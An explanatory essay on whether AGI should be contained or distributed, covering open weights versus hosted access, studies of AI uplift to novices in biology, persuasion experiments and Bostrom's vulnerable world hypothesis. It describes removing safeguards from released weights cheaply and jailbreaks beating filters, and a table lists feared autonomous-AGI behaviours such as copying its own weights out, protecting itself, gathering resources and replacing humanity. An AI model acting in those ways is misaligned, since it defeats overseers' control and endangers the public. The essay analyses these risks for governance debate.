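# Containing or Distributing Artificial General Intelligence

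## What does it mean to contain or to distribute AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual tasks. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build one, and their progress has raised the question of who should be allowed to have it. People who favour containment want enforced limits on who can build, possess or use an AGI, and for what purposes. People who favour distribution want the general public to have the AGI itself, not just the medicines, software or discoveries that its owners choose to share. Writers use both words loosely, and have used "containment" to mean quite different things.

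### What counts as AGI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes that, according to leaked documents, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft instead defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. He also explains that the popular phrase "human-level AI" is of little use because people's abilities differ enormously, and a machine may be far above them at one skill and well below at another. Expert performance across most tasks is a clearer standard, though people can still disagree about what counts as "most".

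Aguirre separates three properties that the term "AGI" tends to combine. Intelligence is competence at a task, generality is the breadth of tasks, and autonomy is independence of action. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A system can also be intelligent and general without being autonomous. OpenAI's model o1 scored 78% on a test of PhD-level science questions on which human experts average 70%, and it could also program, translate and write essays. As a chat assistant, it did none of this until somebody typed a request, and that person had to take any action in the world.

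A non-autonomous AGI would perform at expert level in most fields. It would answer questions and carry out requests, but it would not pursue aims of its own or act without being asked. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems with all three properties, so a non-autonomous AGI would meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* but not his.

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios (2026) reported under that title. A week later, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that Brockman had not defined AGI and that there is no generally accepted test for it. Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions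 from many fields. Some researchers who used the term AGI long before the companies did are still not persuaded. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

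### Weights, hosted services and open release

Present-day AI models are neural networks, mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. To train a network, developers set it a task such as predicting the next word of a text, score the result and adjust the weights slightly to improve the score, repeating the process an enormous number of times. Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, the same work would take around a billion years. This computing power, known as "compute", and other expenses bring the cost of developing a leading model to hundreds of millions of dollars.

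Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. Aguirre estimates that producing text at human speed takes roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, the operations used in one training run would keep the model producing text for about three hundred years. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights avoids the computation needed for training.

Most people use these models as a hosted service. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests through an app or other software and receive only the answers. This lets the developer train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor and close accounts. Governance researchers call this arrangement "structured access", and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes its purpose as letting the developer enforce rules of use, monitor use and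 revoke access. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, attackers still get past the safeguards at a high rate, often with only carefully worded prompts. But a developer that learns of a weakness can fix it for every user at once.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Open-source release is a stricter standard that most "open" models do not meet, since it normally includes the training code and data under a permissive licence. People who download the weights can run them on their own or rented machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, while someone else might use the same technique to remove its refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that this takes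 minimal money and effort, and that users with harmless purposes sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident.

Some developers have tried to build the protection into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* rates this as ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

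Nobody can recall weights after release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has downloaded the file can keep it and post it elsewhere. If the developer discovers a flaw and publishes a corrected version, users don't have to switch to it. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence expressly prohibited such use.

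### Levels of access

A developer therefore has more than two options, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. The usual starting point is the six-step scale in Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which runs from a fully closed model to a fully open one. The steps describe what a developer releases, but when the question is who may have AGI, it is more useful to ask what a member of the public can do at each step and what the developer can still prevent.

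| Level of access | What a person can do | What the developer can still prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products only | Use results that others obtained with the AGI | Any request from outside | The proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that an unreleased OpenAI model produced in 2026 |
| Filtered use of a hosted service | Make requests of one's own, within the safeguards | Harmful requests that the safeguards catch; further use by anyone it bars | GPT-6 Astra for paying customers |
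| Unfiltered use of a hosted service | Make requests that the safeguards would block for others | Further use, by closing the account | Approximately, Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities, which OpenAI keeps to a small group of trusted testers |
| Holding the weights | Run, alter, copy and pass on the model | Nothing in practice | DeepSeek's R1 |
| Being able to train one | Build a new AGI with whatever safeguards one likes, or none | Nothing | The leading developers themselves |

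Some services fall between these levels. For example, some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own machines, so customers can change its behaviour without receiving the weights. A single model can also be at two levels at once, as OpenAI's Astra is. OpenAI judged that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance, and it gave the public access to the model but withheld that capability.

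The largest difference in access is between using a hosted model and possessing its weights, because a developer can revoke any access short of possession, for example by closing a user's account. Theft can also give others the weights without the developer deciding to release them. The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but it also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

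Having a model's weights is not enough to use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, stress that the holder also needs the machines and skill to run them. Models that reason at length before answering need more computing power. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3, on one set of puzzles, used about 10²⁰ operations for every second that a competent person would have needed. At that rate, the number of operations in a whole training run would cover only one to twelve days of the person's work, compared with three centuries for simple text production. So a person with a stolen or downloaded AGI and one rented computer might get much less out of it than a company with a data centre. Fewer still could train such a model, because even when a developer publishes its code and data along with the weights, only those with enough compute can repeat the training.

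### What "distribution" can mean

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, identified four goals behind calls to "democratise" AI: wider use of it, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits and a wider say in its governance. These goals can conflict, since a well-informed electorate with a say in governance might vote against releasing a model's weights.

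"Distributing AGI" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean sharing the benefits, which doesn't require public access, since a company could run an AGI privately, publish the cures it finds and pay out the profits. It can also mean letting people put their own questions to the AGI, or handing over the weights or the means to train a new model. Companies have promised different kinds of distribution. OpenAI's charter refers to AGI that "benefits all of humanity", which the company could honour without giving the public access to the model. Meta, according to Aguirre in 2025, planned to develop AGI and release it openly.

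Distribution in the proper sense starts when the public can use the AGI itself, not just its products. A hosted service open to everyone is therefore a form of distribution, even though it keeps the weights contained. Much of the practical disagreement is about whether to go further and release the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. It lists the distribution of power among their benefits and a greater potential for misuse among their dangers.

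### What "containment" can mean

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) the word refers to a secure environment in which researchers can test a single, possibly dangerous system.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, gave containment a much wider meaning in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. He defines it as society's ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage, as quoted on the P2P Foundation's wiki. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an excerpt from the book, Suleyman describes interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms and warns against imagining a "magic box" that seals a technology away. In an Axios interview, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he named the strict licensing of aircraft as a success. That licensing restricts the people who build and fly airliners, while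 letting almost anyone board one.

Containment, on this definition, is an ability that society may not have. Suleyman's opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", but his last offers ten steps towards it. In their review, *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) doubted that any nation or international body could detect and prevent uncontained AI development worldwide.

Nonproliferation, a narrower term from nuclear arms control, means preventing more actors from acquiring a dangerous capability. Aguirre compares AI to nuclear weapons and expects its longer-term containment to need international agreements, as the control of nuclear weapons does now. Suleyman treats nonproliferation as one part of containment. In his book, he calls "some measure of anti-proliferation" necessary and concedes that this entails real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders.

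The dispute over who may have AGI is about society's power to limit the technology, and especially to limit who possesses it. A flawless test chamber in one laboratory would not change society's power to limit AGI or the limits on who may possess it.

### Containing and aligning

Alignment means making an AI system do what its developers or users intend, or what is good. In Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), containing a system means securing and controlling it, while aligning it means making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. "Containment has to come first," he wrote in a post on X in January 2026, "or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely." He argued that people can't steer a system they don't control. He also told Bloomberg that both containment and alignment were "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools, as MIT Sloan Management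 Review Middle East reported.

The danger described in these remarks is a machine that escapes its makers' control. The argument about steering has little force against an AGI that pursues no aims and waits for instructions. But the November essay also makes a point that applies to obedient systems. Suleyman writes that all of humanity would have to do the containing and aligning all the time, including every commercial laboratory, start-up and government, as well as "bad actors" and "crazy garage tinkerers".

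The central thesis of the case for containment is therefore that, once AGI can be built, aligning one system, even perfectly, does not determine what everyone else will do with theirs. Aguirre observes that an AGI must be aligned with someone or something, such as its user or society as a whole. An AGI aligned with its user does what that user wants, and some users want terrible things. An AGI aligned with society would refuse terrible requests, but this protects the public only if every other AGI that an attacker could reach refuses too. Someone who holds the system's weights can train the refusals away, and someone able to train another AGI can leave them out from the start. Aguirre therefore holds that many of the risks would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment.

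## Why would an AGI that never acts on its own still cause harm?

A non-autonomous AGI does nothing until somebody makes a request, so any harm it does begins with a person. The argument that the public would still be in danger has five premises:

1. An AGI gives expert help in almost any field to whoever asks.
2. The user supplies the aim and the action, and can make the AGI work through a long task by running it in a loop.
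3. A deep understanding of the world serves good and harmful ends alike.
4. A large public includes a few people who want to do terrible things and far more who want an ordinary advantage over their rivals.
5. Safeguards do not survive the release of a model's weights.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The first is that somebody will eventually use an AGI to kill a great many people. For that to happen, the AGI's help must make up for skills the attacker lacks, and the safeguards must fail. The second is that widespread use of AGI would gradually damage society through manipulation and competition. This could happen even if every safeguard worked, since a company that uses an AGI to outsell its rivals isn't making a forbidden request.

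### How much can expert advice do for a beginner?

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. Completing a piece of work still takes more than a good answer, especially when the work requires manual skill and laboratory equipment.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of what beginners can do with such answers in a laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked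 without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial was harmless.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models had its largest lead in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

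The trial makes it unlikely that the models of 2025 give beginners a very large benefit, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the central tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do. On the other hand, people with some training might have gained more than the participants, who were all beginners and often could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

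The trial's implications for AGI depend on why the participants failed. One explanation is "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that was the whole problem, a better model would help little. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They also found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. An AGI matches experts by definition, so bad advice would be much less of an obstacle to its users. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on lab inexperience for protection. Even so, more accurate advice is not yet evidence that more beginners would succeed in the lab.

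The results are much clearer for work that people can finish on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. These beginners also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that the users limited the models' performance.

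Most earlier studies had found less benefit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several trials from 2024 and 2025 that found no significant benefit, and one that found a 2.53-fold improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

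A test on a newer model is inconclusive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which beginners planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The company compared Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and concluded that neither gave material help. But the trial had few participants, one of whom had an extreme result, and the company reports that the results were not statistically significant. The comparison was also designed to measure how much danger Beam's release would add when Kimi K3 was already available. That helps a company decide whether to release a model, but it provides little information about how dangerous an AGI would be. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

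Even a large improvement in laboratory skill might raise the danger by a smaller factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a hypothetical repeat of the Hong trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Who acts, if the AGI doesn't?

A chat assistant becomes an agent when somebody writes a short program around it. The program gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step. It carries out that step, such as searching the web or running code, then returns the result and prompts the model again until the task is done. The model still only responds to requests, but most of them now come from the program. The person who started the program supplies the goal but no longer has to understand the steps or even watch them.

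Whether an AGI is autonomous therefore depends partly on how people run it. A company that hosts an AGI could forbid such loops, limit their length or monitor them, but someone who holds the weights can write any program around them. Long loops tend to go wrong because a mistake at one step can ruin every later step, but a system as reliable as a human expert would make fewer mistakes.

Loops can also act on the physical world. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments. Ordering an experiment there takes less practical skill than performing it. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar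 molecules, not cells or animals, and Turner notes that they do not show that a beginner could do dangerous work this way. The owner of such a laboratory can also decide whose orders to accept. For now, an attacker who wants to do something physical needs either practical skill or the cooperation of people who have it.

### Can people have the useful knowledge without the dangerous knowledge?

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that an AGI could not be an expert in medicine without knowing something about causing disease, because any sufficiently deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use".

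Nielsen's main example is the design of viruses for medical purposes. Doctors use modified viruses to deliver gene therapies and to treat some cancers. To make these treatments safe and effective, researchers have to understand how a virus spreads, how it avoids the immune system and what makes it harmful. People who learn to control these properties can often use the same knowledge to make a virus more dangerous. Nielsen finds the same pattern in physics. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons.

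Developers have tried to separate beneficial knowledge from dangerous knowledge. The Arc Institute, a biology research organization, trained its model Evo 2 on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms but left out every virus that infects animals, plants or other complex life. As a result, the model is extremely poor at producing viruses that infect people. Nielsen objects that developers of gene therapies need this ability, so they have a commercial reason to restore it, and he expects that to be easy.

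Molecular cloning, or assembling and copying pieces of DNA, is a smaller example. It was one of the tasks on which the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did worst. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes how GPT-5 made a cloning procedure more efficient in work with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. Cloning is routine in legitimate research, and few biologists would want a model that refused to discuss it.

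Nielsen admits that his argument is a heuristic. He points out that the idea that one can turn any dial both ways does not even fit nuclear weapons well, because they depend on a chain reaction and not on a gradual adjustment. He thinks whether deeper understanding does more good than harm is an empirical question. A model can also withhold knowledge it has. A hosted AGI could explain how vaccines work and still refuse to plan an outbreak, and very few patients would be worse off. So the dual-use premise does not show that every useful answer is dangerous. If Nielsen is right, though, an AGI good enough to transform medicine will also contain the knowledge needed to do great harm, and only its safeguards will keep that knowledge from people who ask for it.

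### Who would be asking?

In an earlier essay, *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (2025), Nielsen discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By the mid-1990s it had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some with expertise in science and technology. It had chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

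Nielsen attributes the gap between those numbers to a shortage of competence, which an AGI could fill. The case can also support a more hopeful reading, because Aum had money, trained scientists and several years, yet still fell far short of its aims. Part of what stopped it may have been the practical difficulty of producing and spreading a weapon, which good advice reduces but does not remove.

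Such people are rare, but an AGI distributed to the public could still reach many of them. If one user in a million shared the cult's aims, a service with a billion users would have a thousand of them. The problem is smaller when these people have to rely on human experts, because a virologist can refuse to help, report the request or leave, whereas an AGI without safeguards would do none of these things.

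Nielsen also worries about people who don't want to end the world. Many want power over others, and he thinks competition for it could push rivals towards ever more dangerous capabilities. These rivals include national militaries, which he doubts would accept a model that withholds dangerous truths.

### What happens to the safeguards?

Removing the safeguards from released weights has cost very little so far. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) reports that "uncensored" versions appeared soon after each release of Meta's Llama models, and that removing Llama 2's safety features cost about $200 in server fees. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent a few hundred dollars making an open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The group concluded in 2023 that the same would happen to more capable models "no matter how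 robustly safeguarded".

That forecast also covers protections that nobody had yet invented, including better ways to filter training data, so it is less certain than the results on existing models. But a developer who releases an AGI is relying on its protection to hold against everyone who downloads it, including people who have better methods years later.

Nielsen gives another reason to expect models without safeguards, even if no one tampers with them. Every developer shares the clear goal of discovering how the world works, but what a model should refuse depends on shifting social agreement, and developers will decide it differently. Some will leave safeguards out because they think people are entitled to the truth, and others because they work for an army.

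None of this applies directly to an AGI that the public can use only as a hosted service. The safeguards on such a service also have weaknesses. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of the participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses from the models. But the company can correct such failures afterwards. The risk of catastrophe is therefore a much stronger argument against releasing an AGI's weights than against letting everyone use it under supervision.

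### Nielsen's argument that the danger is power

In his essays, Nielsen uses these premises to criticize how most people discuss artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They usually debate whether such a system would escape human control. Nielsen thinks it could, but he considers the fundamental problem to be the power that the machines confer, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines."

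Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that would cause a devastating pandemic and to help release it. Some sceptics would expect the system to refuse, but he replies that other developers will build systems that don't. Others say that the cultist could find the same information online. Nielsen answers that putting together scattered findings is much of what an outstanding scientist does. If a machine does this as well as a team of brilliant scientists, only its safeguards would prevent the cultist from getting what he asked for.

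Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society would cope by other means. Laboratories could screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, police could watch for suspicious purchases, and defenders would have superintelligent help too. People have dealt with thousands of new technologies by fixing problems as they appeared, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. He doubts it will work for long if AI greatly speeds up the discovery of new dangers, because institutions change slowly and experts can misjudge what is coming. His example is Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

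The worst possibility is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. This is a more extreme version of the danger in Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. No one knows whether such a recipe exists. Nielsen thinks it very likely that one does, but acknowledges that equally well-informed people find the idea implausible.

He thinks the focus on rogue machines has led people into two errors. Those who find a machine rebellion hard to believe conclude that there is no existential risk at all. Those who believe one could happen work on alignment, which makes AI easier to sell and so brings superintelligence closer.

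The second claim depends on the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like the ones rated highly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016 without this training, soon learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. ChatGPT, which was trained this way, behaved far better and became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history, which drew enormous sums into AI. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen compared alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random, and so there would be no nuclear threat without it.

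Nielsen calls this kind of work "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers notice at once when a chatbot is abusive, much as airlines pay for safety because crashes cost them money. Companies have less reason to pay for protection against harm that appears years later or affects people who aren't their customers. Nielsen observes that an AI company may take credit for a new drug but is unlikely to take responsibility for a weapon that someone else develops with the same methods.

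Better-behaved chatbots plausibly attracted investment, but nobody has measured how much sooner superintelligence will arrive as a result. If companies would have found another way to make their products acceptable, the researchers who developed these techniques changed little. The criticism also depends on how likely a rogue machine is. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world, its alignment matters most. Nielsen replied that alignment is a necessary but subsidiary goal, which companies will pay for anyway, so an extra researcher does more good elsewhere. In 2023 he had described himself as "genuinely torn" about the choice.

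The argument is also weaker for AGI than for superintelligence. A system that matches human experts can pass on what they know, but it would not necessarily discover a weapon that none of them has found. A user could still run thousands of copies at once, each thinking faster than any person, and enough of this expert work might lead to such a discovery. How soon depends on how much compute the user has, and most members of the public have little.

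Nielsen recommends work that strengthens governance and defences across society, but he does not conclude that companies should keep AI to themselves. In 2025 he "tentatively and with low confidence" counted open source among the strategies that spread power. He reluctantly favoured open models because outsiders can test them more thoroughly. This support is hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay, where he wrote that open source might distribute power more fairly for a while, but that wider availability would make the problem worse in the long term.

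### Which dangers need a machine with its own aims?

The AI Frontiers essay reaches a more alarming conclusion than Nielsen's, partly because it assumes a different kind of AGI, an *autonomous* general intelligence that can match experts while "working completely unsupervised". But some of its claims would be just as true of a non-autonomous AGI.

| Claim in the essay | Does it need an AGI with its own aims? | What people could do with a non-autonomous AGI |
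|---|---|---|
| Users will strip the safeguards from a released AGI | No | Users already do this with released models |
| Criminals, terrorists and rogue states will gain expert knowledge | No | They can ask for it |
| AGI will replace many workers, managers and chief executives | No | Employers can choose to use it |
| An AGI might copy its own weights to the outside world | Yes | Thieves or employees could still leak them |
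| AGI will gather resources, protect itself and multiply like an invasive species | Yes | A user could order something similar by running it in a loop |
| AGI will improve itself and succeed humans as the dominant species | Yes | Developers could use it to design better AI |

The essay's security argument is about who would benefit most from easily available expertise, so it would apply even to a perfectly obedient AGI that never acted on its own. The essay argues that the United States and its allies have a large lead over their enemies in expertise, and that releasing an AGI would be like sending top American specialists to share their knowledge with North Korea. The United States and its allies already have excellent physicists and virologists, so they would gain less than their enemies would.

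The essay reports, however, that many AI experts consider such risks secondary to a rogue AGI, and its title refers to humanity's replacement by a successor species. That outcome requires machines that pursue their own goals. Someone who rejects it can still accept the security argument. Nielsen makes this point about people who dismiss every danger because they find a machine rebellion far-fetched. But the table also shows why the distinction between the two kinds of AGI may not last long. A careless or malicious person could tell an obedient AGI to do most of the harms the essay warns of from an AGI with its own aims.

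### Would a different design help?

Some researchers want to avoid building general-purpose agents at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed using many systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, instead of one machine with its own plans. He argued that together these systems, which he called comprehensive AI services, could do everything an AGI could. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with a stated degree of confidence, without trying to achieve anything in the world.

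Both designs are meant to stop a machine from pursuing aims its makers never intended. They do much less to stop a user who has harmful aims. A Scientist AI that accurately predicts the effects of a chemical would help a poisoner as well as a doctor. A user could also ask it which action is most likely to bring about a certain result, carry out that action and ask again, which would restore much of the agency the designers had left out.

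Each proposal offers some protection against misuse, but that protection depends on who controls access. With Drexler's services, a society could let everyone translate documents while allowing only licensed laboratories to design viruses, which is harder to arrange when one system does both. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. A company could attach such a guardrail to an AGI it hosts, but people who hold an AGI's weights could run it without one.

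### Harm short of catastrophe

Most people who misuse an AGI will want money, votes or influence. There is strong evidence that today's AI can already help them, at least with persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral, and the AI beat them by a further 4.6 points. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment,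 people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell the false claims from the true ones.

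These systems argued for whatever position the researchers assigned, as a non-autonomous AGI would for a political campaign or a confidence trickster. The effects faded, however. After five to ten months, the AI's influence on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation decision. The participants had also agreed to conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give a stranger's chatbot that much time. So the study shows that AI can out-argue skilled people in writing, but not that whoever has it could lastingly change public opinion across a country. But someone seeking a donation or a quick fraudulent payment needs the effect to last only a few minutes.

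Hackenburg and colleagues point out that fraud and disinformation used to need many human workers, which limited their scale. AI removes much of this limit. It can also make new kinds of abuse easy. The AI Frontiers essay gives the example of Unstable Diffusion, an adaptation of an openly released image model that people have used to make fake sexual images of others without their consent.

Even if an AGI never acts on its own, competition could cause harm by pushing people to rely on it, without anyone breaking a rule. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes a chief executive who must use AGI because competitors are using it to make faster and better decisions. The advice is good, so accepting it becomes a habit, until the human role has shrunk to clicking "yes, go ahead". A person still approves every decision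 but no longer understands what they are approving. Aguirre sees the beginnings of this in students who use AI because their classmates do, and in artists and programmers who would otherwise lose work to cheaper rivals. These are illustrations, and he does not measure how common the pressure is or how much harm it does. His chapter also hardly weighs the lower prices and better products that competition brings against the loss of control.

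Aguirre argues that safeguards will do nothing to prevent such effects, because the effects come from using AI "in permitted ways that profit their providers". Keeping AGI away from the public would also do little to prevent them if large companies could still use it. The executive would face the same pressure from any competitor with access, and small firms without an AGI would be worse off than before.

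## Is giving everyone AGI like giving everyone a nuclear weapon?

People who want to contain AGI often compare it to nuclear weapons because they worry that even an obedient AGI might enable an ordinary person to kill on a scale that only a few governments can manage today. How fair the comparison is depends on how many people would want to do this, how many of them an AGI could make capable of it, and how many of those would be stopped in time.

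### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), starts with how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. On 12 September 1933, Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which the idea came to him. Physicists later found that nobody can build a bomb without kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either one takes a great deal of money and effort.

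Bostrom then supposes that physics had turned out differently, and Szilard discovers that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by arranging a battery, some metal and a piece of glass in the right way. He wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and everyone he tells might talk. Even if the American government believes him and bans nuclear physics, the dismissed researchers will wonder what the ban is for, and some will work it out. Scientists in other countries will make the discovery for themselves.

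Once the secret is out, governments can only try to remove the ingredients. They can ban glass and confiscate batteries, but people will hide some, and no civilization can do without metal. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists, and people who want revenge or are merely curious destroy many cities. The survivors abandon the other cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities may execute people on the spot for having forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, rival factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build the weapons any more. The danger returns as soon as a recovering society learns to make glass and electricity again.

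The world avoided all this because of physics, not because anyone was careful. "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom writes.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

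This condition is Bostrom's description of the world as it is, and it has three features. Governments have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Global governance is also limited, so countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

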